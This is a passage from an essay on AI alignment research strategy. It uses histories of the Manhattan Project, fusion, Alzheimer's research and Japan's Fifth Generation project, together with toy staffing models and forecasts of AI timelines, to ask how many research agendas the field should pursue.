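| Thermal diffusion | Heats a tall column of liquid so that the lighter isotope gathers near the heat | Left to the Navy in 1942, revived in 1944 as the first stage | $16 million |

The plant costs come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

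Gosling (2010) writes in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, that the atomic bomb programme's scientific leaders could not pick a favourite among the plutonium route and three methods of separating uranium, so in May 1942 they recommended taking all four towards full production. They had plenty of money and thought the outcome of the war might depend on the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who took charge that September, told the reactor designers that time was worth more than money, so they should pursue several designs if none stood out.

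The centrifuge once seemed the most promising method, but it was the first to be dropped. According to the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*, an experimental machine achieved only 60 percent of the separation that theory predicted, so a plant making 100 grams a day might need 25,000 centrifuges instead of 6,000. The full-scale model shook at certain speeds, its seals leaked, and its motors and bearings kept failing.

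Experts disagreed about the remaining methods. In mid-November the scientific committee ranked gaseous diffusion below the electromagnetic method, which it had briefly considered pursuing alone. Within a month, a review committee ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could make enough uranium to matter, but Groves built plants for both.

Both plants then ran into serious trouble, for unrelated reasons. At the electromagnetic plant, rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnet coils. At the gaseous diffusion plant, nobody could make a good enough barrier. In the summer of 1943 the project's leaders gave up on producing bomb-grade uranium there and decided to use the plant to prepare material for the electromagnetic one.

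The Navy's method had seemed too slow in 1942, but the physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it outside the Manhattan Project. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory designing the bomb, suggested to Groves that Abelson's slightly enriched uranium could feed the electromagnetic plant. According to the Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant running with 2,142 columns, about 21 times as many as Abelson had. The plant could use steam from the power station that engineers were completing for gaseous diffusion.

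The uranium could then pass through all three plants, starting with thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion and finally the electromagnetic plant (National Park Service, *Enriching Uranium*). Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 only from 0.7 to at most 0.9 percent, but that was enough for the same electromagnetic machines to collect roughly a quarter more of it from each batch.

Different methods also suit different steps. Smyth calculates in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 report on the project, that at least 140 times as much uranium must flow through the first stage of separation as through the last. A cheap method that handles bulk material is therefore best at the start, and a more precise one at the end. According to the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb*, it took all three plants to produce enough uranium for the war's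 only uranium bomb.

If Groves had kept only the electromagnetic method, which looked best in November 1942, he would have had no other plants to feed it and probably no uranium bomb by August 1945, though he would still have had plutonium. The programme was less diverse than the number of plants suggests. Measured by cost, the effective number of separation methods was about 2.1. Without thermal diffusion, the cheapest method, it would have been 2.0, even though the uranium bomb depended on that plant's output.

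The drawback of dropping the centrifuge took years to appear. Smyth reports that a small pilot plant eventually ran successfully, with about the separation that theory predicted, but the project shut it down. After the war, engineers improved the centrifuge until it replaced gaseous diffusion, because each centrifuge stage achieves far more separation. The 1942 decision was still reasonable, since Groves wanted a bomb within three years and the full-scale machine didn't work. Gosling says the committee cancelled the centrifuge in November 1942, but the Department of Energy says limited research continued until January 1944, which fits better with Smyth's account of a working pilot plant.

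The programme nearly made the opposite mistake of abandoning the electromagnetic method too early. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*, another chapter of Smyth's report, explains that the programme first rejected the method because charged atoms in a beam repel one another, which was expected to blur the separation. Experiments at Berkeley in the winter of 1941–42 showed that this effect could be largely overcome, and the method later produced the first large amounts of uranium-235.

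The Manhattan Project closed some approaches that were working. At Princeton, a device called the isotron had separated small samples of uranium, but progress was slow, and in February 1943 the project moved most of the isotron staff to the new bomb laboratory. Nelson's reasoning about rival prototypes would support this choice, because those people were more useful elsewhere.

### The tokamak

In nuclear fusion, light atomic nuclei join and release energy. To get useful power from it, physicists must keep a plasma, which is a gas of charged particles, hot and dense for long enough. By the 1960s, laboratories in several countries were trying to hold plasma in place with magnets, and they favoured different designs. Princeton had the stellarator, Britain had worked on devices called pinches, a Californian laboratory had magnetic mirrors, and Moscow had the tokamak. Tokamaks and stellarators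 are both ring-shaped and need a twisted magnetic field. A tokamak gets most of the twist from an electric current in the plasma, while a stellarator gets it from coils outside the plasma.

At a conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, the Soviet team reported that its T-3 tokamak had reached 10 million degrees and kept its heat for more than 10 milliseconds. According to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, that was ten times as long as any other machine had managed. Western physicists found the figures hard to believe and suspected that a small number of very fast electrons had distorted the indirect estimate of the temperature.

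In 1969 five scientists from Britain's Culham Laboratory took their own equipment to Moscow to check the plasma's temperature. They fired a laser into the plasma and recorded the light that its electrons scattered. Hotter electrons move faster and spread the scattered light over a wider range of colours, so the spread gives the temperature. The brightness gives the density. This method, Thomson scattering, measures the bulk of the electrons, so a few fast ones can't distort the result.

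*Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969) reports temperatures from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, or about 1 to 12 million degrees, which agreed with other techniques where the team could compare them. The team measured temperature and density, not how long the plasma kept its heat. But physicists calculate that time by dividing the plasma's stored energy, which depends on temperature and density, by the heating power. Confirming the temperature therefore removed the main reason for doubting claims about how long the plasma kept its heat.

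The Soviet tokamak result was unusually persuasive because critics had thought it unlikely and a team from a rival laboratory confirmed it with its own instruments within about a year. Princeton then converted its largest stellarator into a tokamak and got similar results, and other laboratories built tokamaks too. *Mission to Moscow*, published by Britain's atomic energy authority (UKAEA), credits the team's trip with opening the way to the large tokamaks JET and ITER. UKAEA and ITER have both built their programmes around tokamaks, so their accounts are better evidence of what the choice made possible than of what other designs lost.

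Magnetic mirrors kept their American funding for longer. In 1986 the US government closed a new mirror machine, which had cost $372 million, before anyone had run a plasma experiment in it. Narrowing the programme before building the machine would have been cheaper, and spending a little more after building it would have shown whether it worked.

Groups in Germany and Japan kept working on stellarators because the current inside a tokamak can collapse suddenly and is hard to sustain, so most tokamaks run in pulses. A stellarator doesn't need that current, but the early ones leaked heat and particles. From the 1980s, faster computers let physicists design complicated coils that would greatly reduce the leaks. Germany's Wendelstein 7-X, a large stellarator with such coils, started up in 2015, and later experiments confirmed that the design reduced the type of heat loss it was meant to reduce.

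The stellarator came back because a tool from outside the field had solved one of its main problems and some researchers still knew how to use it. Nobody knows yet whether the tokamak was the better choice, since neither design has produced a working power station.

### The amyloid hypothesis

The amyloid hypothesis holds that Alzheimer's disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain, forming plaques that lead to the death of nerve cells. Its best evidence is genetic. In some families, mutations in the gene for the protein that amyloid-beta comes from, or in the enzyme that cuts it out, cause the disease unusually early. People with Down's syndrome have an extra copy of that gene and also often develop the disease early. A rare variant that reduces amyloid-beta production seems to protect its carriers.

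This was a sensible reason to start making drugs that act on amyloid. But Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's* (2022) reports that decades of work and billions of dollars went into trials of dozens of such drugs, and almost none showed a meaningful benefit. Schneider-Joseph, in *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis*, lists the usual objections before answering them. Some of the research was fraudulent, and the amount of amyloid in a patient's brain is a poor guide to how impaired they are. Some mice bred to make extra amyloid did develop memory problems, but only at amyloid levels much higher than people have.

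In STAT's *The maddening saga of how an Alzheimer's cabal thwarted progress* (2019), Alzheimer's researchers with ideas other than the amyloid hypothesis say they were refused speaking slots at important meetings and advised to pretend that their grant proposals were about amyloid. Investors told several would-be founders of drug companies that they would back only an amyloid approach. STAT also says the amyloid camp was "neither organized nor nefarious". Its members believed in the hypothesis and thought that concentrating money on it was the fastest way to a drug.

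The complaints come from more than two dozen interviews with people whose ideas had lost out, and most scientists whose proposals are rejected think the reviewers were wrong. No one has compared the quality of the rejected proposals with that of the funded ones. Still, the interviewees describe the same pressure from grant reviewers, conference organisers and investors, who did not need to coordinate to exert it.

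One researcher's account suggests how this narrowing can happen without bad faith. The researcher, who worked on an alternative explanation of Alzheimer's, told the Good Science Project that the Alzheimer's Association asked each pair of reviewers to agree on a compromise score for a proposal. Suppose two reviewers give an unusual proposal 9 and 5 out of 10, and a conventional one 8 and 7. The compromise scores will be about 7 and 7.5, so the conventional proposal wins. The unusual proposal would win if one enthusiastic reviewer could decide.

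In March 2019 Biogen stopped its trials of aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, because the drug seemed to be failing. Some months later, according to Scientific American's *A Harder Look at Alzheimer's Causes and Treatments*, Biogen said a new analysis had found a benefit among some patients on the highest doses in one trial, and that it would seek approval. John Hardy, one of the geneticists behind the amyloid hypothesis, said "it has legs, but it's limping". American regulators approved the drug in 2021 because it removed plaques, without clear evidence that it helped patients. Biogen later withdrew it from sale.

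Two later antibodies produced clearer results. In a trial of lecanemab with 1,795 participants, patients on placebo worsened by 1.66 points over 18 months on an 18-point dementia scale, and those on the drug worsened by 1.21. The 0.45-point difference equals about five months of decline at the placebo group's average rate. In a similar trial, donanemab slowed decline on the same scale by about 29 percent. Scans showed brain swelling, which is usually mild but can be dangerous, in about 13 percent of patients on lecanemab and 24 percent on donanemab, compared with about 2 percent on placebo in each trial.

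These results partly support the hypothesis. Removing amyloid slows the disease, so amyloid probably helps cause it. But patients whose plaques had largely gone continued to get worse, so something else must be causing much of the decline by that stage. Defenders reply that doctors start treatment too late. Researchers can only test that with long trials of people who don't yet have symptoms.

Amyloid research gives funders a reason to persist with a leading approach and a reason to fund alternatives early. A funder who had closed amyloid research after the March 2019 failure would have stopped about three years before the first convincing success. One who had spent less on amyloid in the 1990s and more on the alternatives might have found a second target by now, but nobody can know, because the field narrowed and nobody ran those studies at scale.

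### Which history is most like alignment?

| Field | Did researchers agree on the goal? | How quickly could they test progress? | Was there a deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Yes: enough uranium-235 for a bomb | Within weeks, by analysing a sample | Yes: the war |
| Fusion | Yes: a hot, dense plasma that keeps its heat | Within about a year, even for a disputed claim | No |
| Alzheimer's | Yes: slower decline in patients | After 18 months of treatment in a late-stage trial | No, though patients were dying |
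| Alignment | No | Within days on today's models; not yet on the systems people fear | Probably, but nobody knows when |

Of these cases, the Manhattan Project is the most like alignment research in its deadline but the least like it in other ways. Smyth wrote that separating uranium was "fundamentally technical, not scientific", since physicists had already shown that the methods worked in principle and only needed to find out how much they would cost and how long they would take. Some alignment work is like that, such as making a known safeguard cheaper to run. But no one has shown that any method would align a system much more capable than people, even in principle.

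The Manhattan Project is a strange example to cite for concentrating on one approach. Groves controlled the money and could order people to move, but he funded several methods. Anyone proposing a Manhattan Project for alignment therefore needs to say whether they want one manager or one agenda. The history supports only having one manager, and only when that manager can tell whether each method is working.

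The fusion case shows what a decisive test might look like in alignment. A company would have to let researchers from a rival laboratory examine its model with their own tools and measure something both sides had agreed was important. The Soviet fusion team gave its rivals this kind of access during the Cold War, but agreeing on what to measure would be harder in alignment.

Alzheimer's research resembles alignment research more closely than fusion does in how hard the outcome is to test. Plaques are much easier to measure than a patient's decline over many years, so drug developers could show steady progress on plaques while patients hardly benefited. Alignment researchers face the same temptation with any score that is easy to improve, such as a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error or a model's rate of misbehaviour in tests it can recognise. The comparison is imperfect because Alzheimer's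 researchers could eventually test their drugs on the patients they wanted to treat.

### The programmes people forget

These examples are a biased sample. People remember the Manhattan Project because it built a bomb, and a programme that concentrates its people and money and then fails leaves much less to cite.

Suppose governments had launched 100 concentrated research programmes and ten had succeeded. If people remembered nine of the successes and nine of the failures, half of the programmes they remembered would be successes, although only one in ten succeeded. Successes that came from many small groups would also be harder to remember, because they have no single name.

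Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which the country's trade ministry began in 1982, is one of the better-documented disappointments. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project spent ¥54.15 billion ($416.54 million) over ten years and employed about 100 young engineers, fewer people than McAleese counts in interpretability.

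ICOT, the institute that ran the project, based the whole project on the assumption, stated in its *Aim of the Project*, that future computers would mainly draw logical inferences from stores of knowledge. The engineers therefore built their machines and software around logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, the computer can work out that Aiko is Yui's grandmother from a rule defining grandparents and the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yui's father. The engineers also wanted many processors to work on such inferences at the same time.

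Observers still disagree about whether Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project failed. Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025) calls it a commercial failure that nonetheless advanced logic programming on parallel machines. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, say its purpose was to do basic research for the international community, never to make Japanese industry more competitive. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both hardware and software, and for the speed it gained from parallel processing.

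All this praise is for what the engineers achieved within logic programming, and it doesn't show that logic was a better foundation for AI than the alternatives. The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which learn from data instead of following rules that programmers write. The project had many engineers and a working prototype, but it had put all its effort into one paradigm, so its successes could not show whether that paradigm was right. An alignment programme that judged itself only by its progress on today's language models could make the same mistake.

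The Fifth Generation project was large and famous enough that people still argue about it. Smaller failures are more easily forgotten, which is also a reason for caution about using the phage group as a model for building an agenda. The American bomb programme also looks different beside the wartime programmes that failed. Gosling notes that Germany's scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start, and that Japan's programme lost out to growing shortages. The United States ran more methods in parallel than either, but it also spent about $2.2 billion and had oceans protecting its factories, so its one success can't show how much the parallel methods contributed.

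A historian could reduce this bias by choosing the programmes before looking at how they ended. For example, they could list every large research programme that one ministry started in a given decade, record how many approaches each one funded, and only then check which met their goals. Citron and Way took a similar precaution when they let software pick out physics topics instead of choosing famous ones.

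## How should the number of agendas grow with the field?

The Manhattan Project had enough money to pursue several ways of separating uranium at once. Alignment research has far fewer people and much less money, but it is growing. Whether new researchers should start another agenda depends on how much they would add to the existing ones.

### When a second agenda deserves its first researcher

In the earlier example, if *n* researchers work on each agenda, agenda A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/30)) and agenda B independently succeeds with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−*n*/30)).

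Suppose all *N* researchers in the field work on A. One more would raise A's chance of success by about 0.02e^(−*N*/30), an amount that shrinks as A fills up. If that person became the first to work on B instead, B's chance would rise from zero to about 0.01. But B's success matters only if A fails, which has probability 0.4 + 0.6e^(−*N*/30). Writing *x* for e^(−*N*/30), the two gains are equal when

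0.02*x* = 0.01 × (0.4 + 0.6*x*)

The solution is *x* = 2/7, so *N* = 30 × ln 3.5 ≈ 37.6. Everyone should work on A until the field has about 38 researchers, after which some should work on B.

A small field should concentrate because its best agenda still has useful work for each newcomer. In a field of 20, the next researcher adds 1.0 percentage point to the field's chance of success by working on A, but 0.7 by working on B. In a field of 60, all on A, the next researcher adds less than 0.3 points on A and almost 0.5 on B. A has at least a 40 percent chance of failing however many people join it, so B remains useful as a second chance.

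Once the field has more than about 38 people, the best split always has about 38 more people on A than on B, so the field should divide new recruits equally between the two.

| Researchers in the field | Best split (A–B) | Chance of success with everyone on A | Chance of at least one success with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20–0 | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| 50 | 44–6 | 48.7% | 49.1% |
| 100 | 69–31 | 57.9% | 62.9% |
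| 200 | 119–81 | 59.9% | 70.4% |

Just above the threshold, spreading out hardly matters. A field of 50 loses less than half a point by ignoring B, but a field of 200 loses more than ten points.

The threshold of 38 also depends on the assumptions that the agendas are independent and that the field has ranked them correctly.

| Relation between A and B | Field size at which B deserves its first researcher |
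|---|---|
| Independent, but with a one in four chance that B is really the better agenda | About 17 |
| They can't both be sound | About 21 |
| Independent, and A is certainly the better agenda | About 38 |
| Both need an assumption with a 70% chance of being true | About 62 |
| B is sound only if A is | Never |

Uncertainty about which agenda is better more than halves the field size at which a second agenda becomes worth pursuing. If researchers had no idea which was better, even two people should work on different agendas. Alignment has no agreed way to rank its agendas, so a small alignment field has less reason to concentrate than a small field with a clear favourite.

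### A staffing model

In the A and B example, the first person on an agenda makes more difference than any later one. That can't be right if agendas need a critical mass, so a second toy model assumes that an agenda achieves nothing unless it has enough people to finish by a deadline.

Suppose an agenda needs *W* years of work from one person working alone, and *n* people work *n*^λ times as fast as one. It succeeds by time *T* only if

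*T* × *n*^λ ≥ *W*

Each agenda therefore needs *n* = (*W*/*T*)^(1/λ) people, and a field of *N* researchers can support *N*/*n* agendas. If *W* is 50, λ is 0.5 and the deadline is 10 years away, *n* is 5², or 25. A field of 300 researchers can support 12 agendas, and a field of 600 can support 24.

An agenda needs enough staff to succeed, but it can still fail because its approach may be unsound. If each agenda has an independent 10 percent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one succeeds is 72 percent for the smaller field with 12 agendas (1 − 0.9¹²) and 92 percent for the larger field with 24 (1 − 0.9²⁴).

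These figures fall sharply if the agendas share an assumption. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the assumption is false and all the agendas fail. If it is true, each agenda still has its 10 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 43 percent with 12 agendas and 55 percent with 24. Adding more agendas that rely on the same assumption could not raise it above 60 percent.

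The second 300 researchers could instead staff 12 agendas that rely on a different assumption. If that assumption also has a 60 percent chance of being true, independently of the first, the field's chance of success rises to 68 percent. Even if it has a 30 percent chance, the field does as well as it would with 24 agendas that all rely on the first assumption. In this model, a growing field should be willing to back an assumption it considers half as likely to be true as its favourite.

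The headcount per agenda depends heavily on λ, and published estimates differ widely. If λ is 0.75, each agenda needs nine people and 300 researchers can support 33 agendas, but if λ is 0.4, each needs 56 people and the same field can support only five. The model's cut-off is also unrealistically sharp. With 300 researchers, 12 agendas of 25 people could all finish in time, but 13 agendas of 23 would all miss the deadline. Real agendas probably produce something useful even when understaffed.

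### What limits the number of agendas

In the staffing model, a field twice as large can run twice as many agendas, because every new agenda is as good as the existing ones and has everything it needs except staff. A real field would run short of at least three things.

The first is good ideas that differ from one another. Suppose a field ranks its agendas, and each is half as likely to be sound as the one above it. If the agendas are independent and returns diminish as they do for A and B, the second agenda is worth starting when the field reaches about 21 people, the third at 62, the fourth at 125 and the eighth at 582. A field of 300 should then run five agendas and a field of 600 eight, compared with 12 and 24 in the staffing model. The number of agendas grows roughly as the square root of the headcount, because the field has to add more people to all the better agendas before the next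 one is worth starting.

Nobody knows how quickly the quality of alignment ideas declines, but the number of papers is a poor guide to the number of ideas. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, built with a language model, and judges most of them "not substantive". It argues that academics write most of them to build a reputation, and that language models offer endless material for novel papers. This is one newcomer's opinion, and the search started from about 350 papers and followed citations, so it probably missed work that academics seldom cite.

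Another reason the number of ideas may not grow with the number of researchers is that everyone reads the same results. The sociologist James Evans argues in *A crowded frontier* that advances now circulate so quickly that scientists crowd onto the same frontier and imagine the same combinations of ideas and methods.

Senior researchers are also scarce, as Kidd warned. By one estimate from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships in AI safety that year, three to four times McAleese's count of the field's technical staff in 2025. Many of them are junior and need mentors. If a field of 600 had only 15 people able to lead an agenda, it would have 15 agendas in the staffing model instead of 24, and its chance of success (if the agendas share no assumption) would be 79 percent instead of 92. The other 225 researchers could join existing agendas,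 but in this model that would not raise the chance of success.

Computing power sets a similar limit on experimental work. If each agenda needed $2 million of computing a year and the field had $30 million, it could run only 15 agendas, however many researchers it hired. The same writer reports that MATS fellows each get $12,000 for computing, which is enough to create good datasets but not to train models close to the most capable ones. Theoretical agendas need much less computing, so a field that gains people faster than computing power could put more of its recruits into theory, if it can find people able to lead them.

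### How growing fields behave

*Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* says that the best ways to grow a new field "remain unclear", and nobody has run an experiment in which similar fields grew with different numbers of agendas. There is better evidence about what happens to new ideas when a field gets very large.

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published in 241 subjects between 1960 and 2014. The ranking of a subject's 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year in larger subjects. The correlation between consecutive years' rankings was 0.25 in subjects that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in subjects that published 100,000.

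The most-cited papers also took a larger share of citations as a field grew. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent of its papers, ranked by citations, received 8.6 percent of the citations, and the bottom half received 43.7 percent. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 16.7 percent, and the bottom half received slightly more than 20 percent.

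Chu and Evans offer two explanations. The first is that readers and reviewers who have too much to read judge a new paper by its relation to papers they already know, so researchers have a reason to present their work as an extension of something famous. The second is that new ideas compete with one another, which Chu and Evans compare to grains falling on a pile of sand. When grains fall slowly, one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small slides interfere with one another and none spreads far.

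If this is right, a growing field won't automatically gain agendas. Most newcomers will attach their work to the largest existing agendas, and a new agenda may fail to attract readers even if it is good.

Chu and Evans acknowledge that their study can't show that size is the cause. The obvious alternative is age, since small new fields may try several lines of inquiry, settle on a productive one, and then grow because of it. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* controls for calendar year and for lasting differences between subjects. With these controls, a tenfold rise in papers was associated with a rise of 0.09 in the correlation between successive rankings, about the same as 15 years of ageing. The raw comparison implies a rise of about 0.25, so more than half of the apparent effect of size may come from other differences.

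They also found that a smaller share of papers was disruptive in larger fields. The share was 49 percent in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 27 percent at 10,000 and 13 percent at 100,000. This result is less certain, because it uses the score that Huang and Xie dispute, and part of the decline could come from longer reference lists in large fields. The finding about the most-cited papers doesn't depend on that score.

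Alignment is still near the small end of this range. Two of the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 999 AI safety papers in 2026. The total across all three doubled between 2024 and 2025, and if it kept doubling every year, it would pass 10,000 in 2029. But many of the researchers writing these papers also read and cite the rest of machine learning, which is much larger, so alignment may already have some of the problems of a large field.

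Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, looked at how scientists choose what to study as a field matures. They treated biomedical knowledge as a network of chemicals, linking two chemicals when a paper or patent reported a relationship between them. They counted a chemical as important if it had many links, and an experiment as difficult if it joined two distant parts of the network.

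Over 30 years of papers and patents, scientists mostly worked close to well-studied chemicals and became more cautious over time. Rzhetsky and colleagues then used a supercomputer to compare thousands of other strategies on a sample of the network of links between chemicals. They measured efficiency by how many experiments it took to find a given share of the links known today, as Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*. The cautious strategy was efficient while the network was new, but later it wasted effort by repeating experiments and neglecting distant links.

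UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports that the most efficient strategies became riskier as the field matured. Rzhetsky said that concentrating on a small part of the network "works for new fields", where many experiments have a good chance of finding something. Publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery, which supports asking researchers to write up abandoned alignment agendas.

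These results fit the two-agenda example, in which a field should concentrate while its best agenda offers easy gains and spread out later. But this advice may not apply to a field without a paradigm. Biologists agree on what counts as a link between two chemicals and can tell when they have found one, so a new field of biology that concentrates on its best-known molecules will soon learn something. Alignment researchers who concentrate on the wrong idea might not discover their mistake for years. The other account, in which small fields explore before they settle, may describe alignment better.

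Outside experts also questioned the interpretation. Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices at Stanford, said in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015) that scientists might have good scientific reasons for their cautious choices, which an observational study can't rule out. His colleague John Ioannidis said gradual progress and synthesis may sometimes matter more than disruption. The efficiency measure favours exploration because it counts how many links scientists find, not how useful each one is. The two studies also aren't fully independent, because James Evans worked on both.

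### Did alignment's growth add agendas?

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports that the number of technical safety organisations has grown by 24 percent a year, slightly faster than the number of staff. His model assumes that existing teams stayed the same size, so these figures are not evidence that they did.

His list of organisations is more useful because it gives each one's founding year and category. Twenty were founded in 2024 or 2025, and together they have 107 FTEs.

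| Type of organisation founded in 2024 or 2025 | Organisations | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 6 | 57 |
| Other categories that already had an organisation | 11 | 43 |
| Categories with no earlier organisation | 3 | 7 |

The three new categories are provably safe AI, monitoring of models' written reasoning, and the risk of getting locked into a bad future. The second row includes LawZero, which McAleese lists under miscellaneous research although it has its own agenda. About 16 percent of the FTEs at young organisations work on new agendas if LawZero's counts as new, and about 7 percent if it doesn't.

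The field also lost some variety when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped its technical research in 2024. McAleese counts 18 FTEs in agent foundations across all the years he covers, 10 of them at the institute, so at most eight remain.

*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) covers a longer period, documenting 323 events in 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026. It records 24 new organisations in 2024 and seven in 2025, more than McAleese does, and many of them have between one and five people. The writer concludes that the field appeared to be consolidating but was really gaining many small specialist groups. Most of the examples, though, work on interpretability, AI security and evaluations, areas that were already large. The writer also warns that recent years have more events partly because they were searched more thoroughly.

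The number of agendas can also appear to fall when one absorbs another. The genealogy's last event for reward modelling, which teaches a model what people prefer, is from 2017. But researchers still use the method to train language models on human feedback, and the number of preprints on such training rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

Arb Research's surveys can't by themselves show whether the number of agendas has grown. They collected about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but *Methodology* explains that the reviewers searched harder in 2025 and redrew the list of agendas. The 2025 survey has new sections on better training data, written specifications for models and training a model's character, among others. Some of these may be new agendas and others new names for existing work. Sorting the 2023 and 2024 links into the 2025 categories could show which are which.

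Newer areas still make up a small share of the conference papers. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring and scheming together account for 142 of the 2,328 safety papers, or 6 percent. Overall, the evidence suggests that alignment added agendas as it grew, but most of its new people joined old ones. Some of that made sense if the older agendas still needed people.

The kind of organisation a growing field creates may affect which agendas its recruits work on. Economists who studied drug development found that firms with a single experiment tend to converge on the most promising approach, while firms with several diversify so that their experiments don't all fail for the same reason. In their data, one more experiment per firm was associated with a much wider range of drug targets, and a wider range made it more likely that at least one drug would reach human trials.

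The newest alignment organisations average about five people, enough for one or perhaps two projects, and more than half of their staff work on interpretability. Each founder may have chosen reasonably, as each chemist did in Kitcher's example. A funder who wants recruits to start new agendas could give some organisations enough money for several unrelated projects, or give researchers grants that aren't tied to one project, as Evans recommends. The organisations' leaders would still have to choose projects that rest on different assumptions.

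## Do shorter timelines call for fewer agendas or more?

The staffing model in the previous section gave every agenda ten years to finish. Forecasters disagree about whether the field has that long.

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update puts the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has an internal goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but says the company may fail completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune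 sumbră* (2026). The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects a much longer wait. Its median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a one in four chance of its happening by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, give a median of 2047. Definitions explain part of the gap, since the panel's AI has to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, not just in AI research.

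### Forecasts that change faster than agendas

The November forecast relies heavily on a report by METR. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from it in several ways and got dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker than it looks, because most of the methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures about itself.

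Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. He relies on internal data from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents are improving fast, but a system that fails at more than half of such short tasks can't yet replace a research staff.

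The panel's forecasts have tended to be too late. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that experts had expected too little and superforecasters even less. The panel's own survey had a similar problem. Its experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a person up to about three and a half hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Before the survey closed in May, METR had already reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes. The panel's 2050 forecast is therefore probably too late, but 2027 could still be too early.

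Individual forecasters have also changed their minds quickly. Eli Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his date for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that every group of experts has shortened its estimates and that none is especially reliable. An agenda takes years, so a funder who reorganised the field after every new forecast would keep breaking up teams before they finished their work. It is safer to look for choices that work under several deadlines.

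### The argument for fewer

In the staffing model, an agenda that would take one person *W* years needs (*W*/*T*)^(1/λ) people to finish in *T* years. If *W* is 50 and λ is 0.5, cutting the time from ten years to five raises the number needed from 25 to 100. A field of 600 researchers can then support 6 agendas instead of 24. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 92 percent to 47 percent.

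The size of the fall depends on λ, because halving the time multiplies the staff each agenda needs by 2^(1/λ).

| λ | Agendas with 10 years left | Agendas with 5 years left | Chance of success, 10 years | Chance of success, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 6 | 92% | 47% |
| 0.75 | 66 | 27 | Over 99% | 94% |
| 1 | 120 | 60 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The bottom rows are too optimistic, since they assume the field has dozens of equally good, independent ideas. But they show that a short deadline does the most harm where researchers get in one another's way.

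With two years left and λ at 0.5, each agenda would need 625 people. Even if the whole field worked on one agenda, it would narrowly miss the deadline, so concentration alone can't solve the problem.

An agenda whose serial steps take longer than the deadline cannot finish in time, however many people work on it. Soares thought that theoretical work was the most serial, and theorists are also the least likely to rely on the assumption that dangerous systems will resemble today's language models. The six agendas that could finish within five years may therefore all share that assumption. If it has a 40 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one of them succeeds falls from 47 to 28 percent.

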